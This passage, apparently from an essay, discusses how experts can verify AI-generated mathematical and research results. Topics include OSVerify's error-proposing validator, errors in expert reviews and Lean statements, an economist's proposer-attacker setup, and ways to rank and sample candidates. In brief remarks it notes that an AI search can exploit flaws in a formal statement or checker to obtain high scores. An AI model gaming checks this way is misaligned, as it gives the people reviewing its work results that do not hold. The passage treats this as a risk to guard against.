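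2. A *validator* receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It makes this judgment 16 times for each error.
3. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error received.
4. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set so that it rejects few valid solutions.

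The idea is that a model can check whether a reported error is real more easily than it can find an error. The validator has to be strict, because each false alarm is another chance to reject a valid solution. If the proposer raised ten false alarms about a valid solution and the validator had a 2% chance of wrongly confirming each one, the solution would have an 18% chance of rejection.

The researchers compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. They used three sets of mathematical solutions and chose weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the model doing the checking. The table shows the results for one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, with at most 5% of valid solutions rejected. The last two columns apply the formula above, assuming that 1% of candidates are valid.

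| Set of solutions | Invalid ones rejected by voting | Invalid ones rejected by OSVerify | Reviews per valid result, voting | Reviews per valid result, OSVerify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 65 | 32 |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 33 | 17 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 68 | 45 |

On average, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did. Training the validator on labeled examples of serious and harmless errors increased the reduction to 57%. Voting still did worse when the number of votes was increased from 16 to 64. But even with OSVerify, an expert reviewing solutions to research problems would have to read about 45 to find a valid one.

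The table is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested it on. The sets are also small. Hard2Verify has 37 valid solutions and FirstProof-Eval has 35, so a 5% limit allows only one wrong rejection in each. In Putnam100, the valid solutions are all official and the invalid ones all came from AI models, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

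In a fairer test, the researchers set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions in Putnam100 and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected none, because the same procedure set a threshold that even 16 negative verdicts out of 16 didn't meet. Two wrong rejections out of 50 is within the 5% limit, but it is also compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

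### Mistakes in papers whose conclusions survived

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify, with a much stronger model, to review 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The papers' main conclusions remained valid after revision.

These mistakes therefore did not make the 11 papers false discoveries. Rejecting the papers would have discarded 11 good results, and accepting them unchanged would have left errors for other mathematicians to rely on. For work like this, it makes more sense to let reviewers return a paper for repair than to limit them to accepting or rejecting it.

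OSVerify has also found more serious errors. Liu describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture from 2022. OSVerify found a major error, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

Liu helped develop OSVerify, and these are selected successes. They show that it can find errors that other AI reviewers miss, but not how often it does so or how many false alarms experts had to check. Still, such tools have clearly improved since May 2025, when the best model tested in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* found 21.1% of the errors in a set of scientific papers, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported counted as correct.

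### When the experts are wrong

Expert reviews and answer keys also contain errors. METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. If experts wrongly reject 20% of the valid candidates they see, the number of reviews needed to confirm one valid result rises from 11 to about 14, and some discoveries are lost after passing every automatic check.

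A faulty answer key can have the same effect. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, notes that a substantial fraction of the original problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, contained errors. Epoch AI later released a corrected version. If a problem's official answer is wrong, a correct solution is marked wrong and a model that makes the same mistake as the problem's author gets credit.

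Experts can also accept wrong work. PhD-level mathematicians had labeled 42 of the solutions in Hard2Verify as valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined these 42 and found five invalid, which another expert confirmed. One of the five depended on a false claim about dividing a rectangle into smaller ones, which a simple drawing with three rectangles disproves.

People are more likely to discover a wrong acceptance than a wrong rejection, because they use the candidates they accept and usually give rejected ones no further attention. One remedy is to require a specific reason for every rejection and let someone challenge it. A second expert can then check the alleged error without reviewing the whole solution. If the error isn't real, the candidate should go back for a full review, since it may contain other errors.

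### What a proof checker leaves for people

In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Liu describes it as a Lean formalization, reportedly of about 17 million lines. No expert could review that many lines, but Lean's kernel can check every step. People still have to read the theorem's formal statement and the definitions it relies on to make sure they match the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. The statement and definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

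Ammanamanchi and colleagues found defective statements in widely used Lean benchmarks, including some with contradictory assumptions. Mathematicians have also argued about the wording of a much more prominent result, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI released in September 2026. It showed that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean version has about 230,000 lines, and Liu reports a dispute over whether its formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. The dispute shows that experts can disagree about a result even when a computer has checked every step, though it doesn't establish that the theorem was misstated.

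Reviewing statements can save a lot of expert time, because one review covers every proof of the same statement. If an AI system makes 1,000 attempts at each of 20 problems, experts need to check 20 statements instead of up to 20,000 proofs. They should ideally do this before the search starts, so that the system can't exploit a flaw in a statement. They can also test a statement by finding an example that satisfies all its assumptions, or by checking that it gives the right answer in a simple case they understand.

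A proof checker also can't show whether a result is new. AI systems produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026, but one of the problems, number 397, turned out to have appeared in a Chinese competition in 2012.

### An economist's proposer and attacker

Economists rarely write their theories in a form that a proof checker can read. Moran Koren, an economist at Ben-Gurion University, instead used one AI model to challenge another's work on designing a system of payments that would discourage students and teachers from manipulating grades. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, and Koren decided which objections were right. He also ran numerical simulations to check some of the claims.

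Codex helped to correct three claims that Koren had at first believed:

- Claude claimed that a property of the incentives held in every case. Codex found a counterexample with two students and two courses, which showed that it held only on average.
- Another claim was that the payments would balance, so that nobody would have to cover a deficit. Codex showed that this was impossible.
- Claude also claimed that the method needed a special way of estimating students' ability. Codex showed that the standard way already had the required property.

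Many of the other objections were false alarms. Codex sometimes treated standard conventions as errors or demanded more generality than the result needed. Koren therefore treats each objection as "a lead, not a verdict" and checks the algebra himself. He found that correct objections usually included a counterexample or identified a particular step that didn't follow, which made them faster to confirm.

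This division of labor reduces the expert's work, but Koren's triage starts with the objections that Codex raises, so no objection will alert him to a mistake that both models make. The models came from different companies, which may help, but more capable models tend to share errors even across companies. The simulations offer better protection because they provide a different kind of evidence, although they can't test every claim.

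Koren also ran two other versions of the project, one with a single model and one with a team of agents and an AI reviewer. Two of the three runs independently arrived at the same unusual formula, which he argues makes it more trustworthy. Their agreement is some evidence, but both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 and started from the same economics paper, so they could have made the same mistake. The single model produced the most polished output of the three, but that output was also the least verified.

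This was one problem with one pair of models, and Koren warns that the mathematics in his draft remains unverified. The experiment shows that an attacking model can catch real errors, but not how many errors both models missed. To estimate that number, an expert would also have to check some claims that the attacker had accepted.

### Which candidates should experts see first?

Experts can reasonably start with the candidates that have the highest expected value per hour of review. This is the chance that a candidate is right, times its value if it is, divided by the hours needed to check it. For example, a possible minor flaw with a value of 1, a 90% chance of being real and a checking time of one hour has an expected value of 0.9 per hour. A possible serious flaw with a value of 10, a 30% chance of being real and a checking time of two hours has an expected value of 1.5 per hour, so it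 should come first.

An AI model can estimate these quantities, but someone has to compare its estimates with what experts find. In an earlier update on its search for flaws, Anthropic reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 candidate flaws its model rated as high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but agreed with the high or critical rating in only 62.4% of cases. A severity label is also almost useless for ranking candidates if it applies to nine out of ten of them. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

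Developers can also make each review faster by combining duplicates before an expert sees them and requiring evidence that is easy to check, such as a short program that triggers a flaw. Cornelißen runs a small search that checks every finding and includes evidence when reporting it. By his own account, maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported, though these may have been easier to fix than Anthropic's.

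However, if experts review only the most promising candidates, they won't learn how good the rest are. Suppose Anthropic's firms reviewed a random sample of 200 of the 31,590 candidate flaws they haven't examined. If about 94% of the sample were real, their estimate for the unexamined flaws would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The firms could then tell whether the high success rate so far also applies to the rest of the queue.

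Experts should also review some rejected candidates, because otherwise they can't find the valid ones that the checker wrongly rejected. But a small random sample is likely to include one only if the checker rejects a large share of the valid candidates. In the earlier example, a checker that rejects 90% of the invalid candidates and 5% of the valid ones rejects 8,915 candidates, only five of them valid. A random sample of 200 would have an 11% chance of including at least one of those five. If the checker had instead rejected half of the valid candidates, the chance of including a valid one would be about 68%.

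Giving the checker candidates that experts already know to be valid, as Nie and colleagues did with the 100 Putnam solutions, is a more efficient way to measure its rate of wrong rejections. Experts can then spend most of their time on rejected candidates that narrowly missed the threshold, plus a few chosen at random in case the checker has an unexpected blind spot. They should judge these without knowing the checker's verdict, which could influence them.

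Some lower-ranked candidates also belong in the sample, because the highest scores may come from flaws in the checker, as they did in the largest docking screens. If many of the top candidates use nearly the same method, experts can review one or two of them first. If that method is an exploit, developers can automatically remove the others that use it, and experts can move on to different methods.
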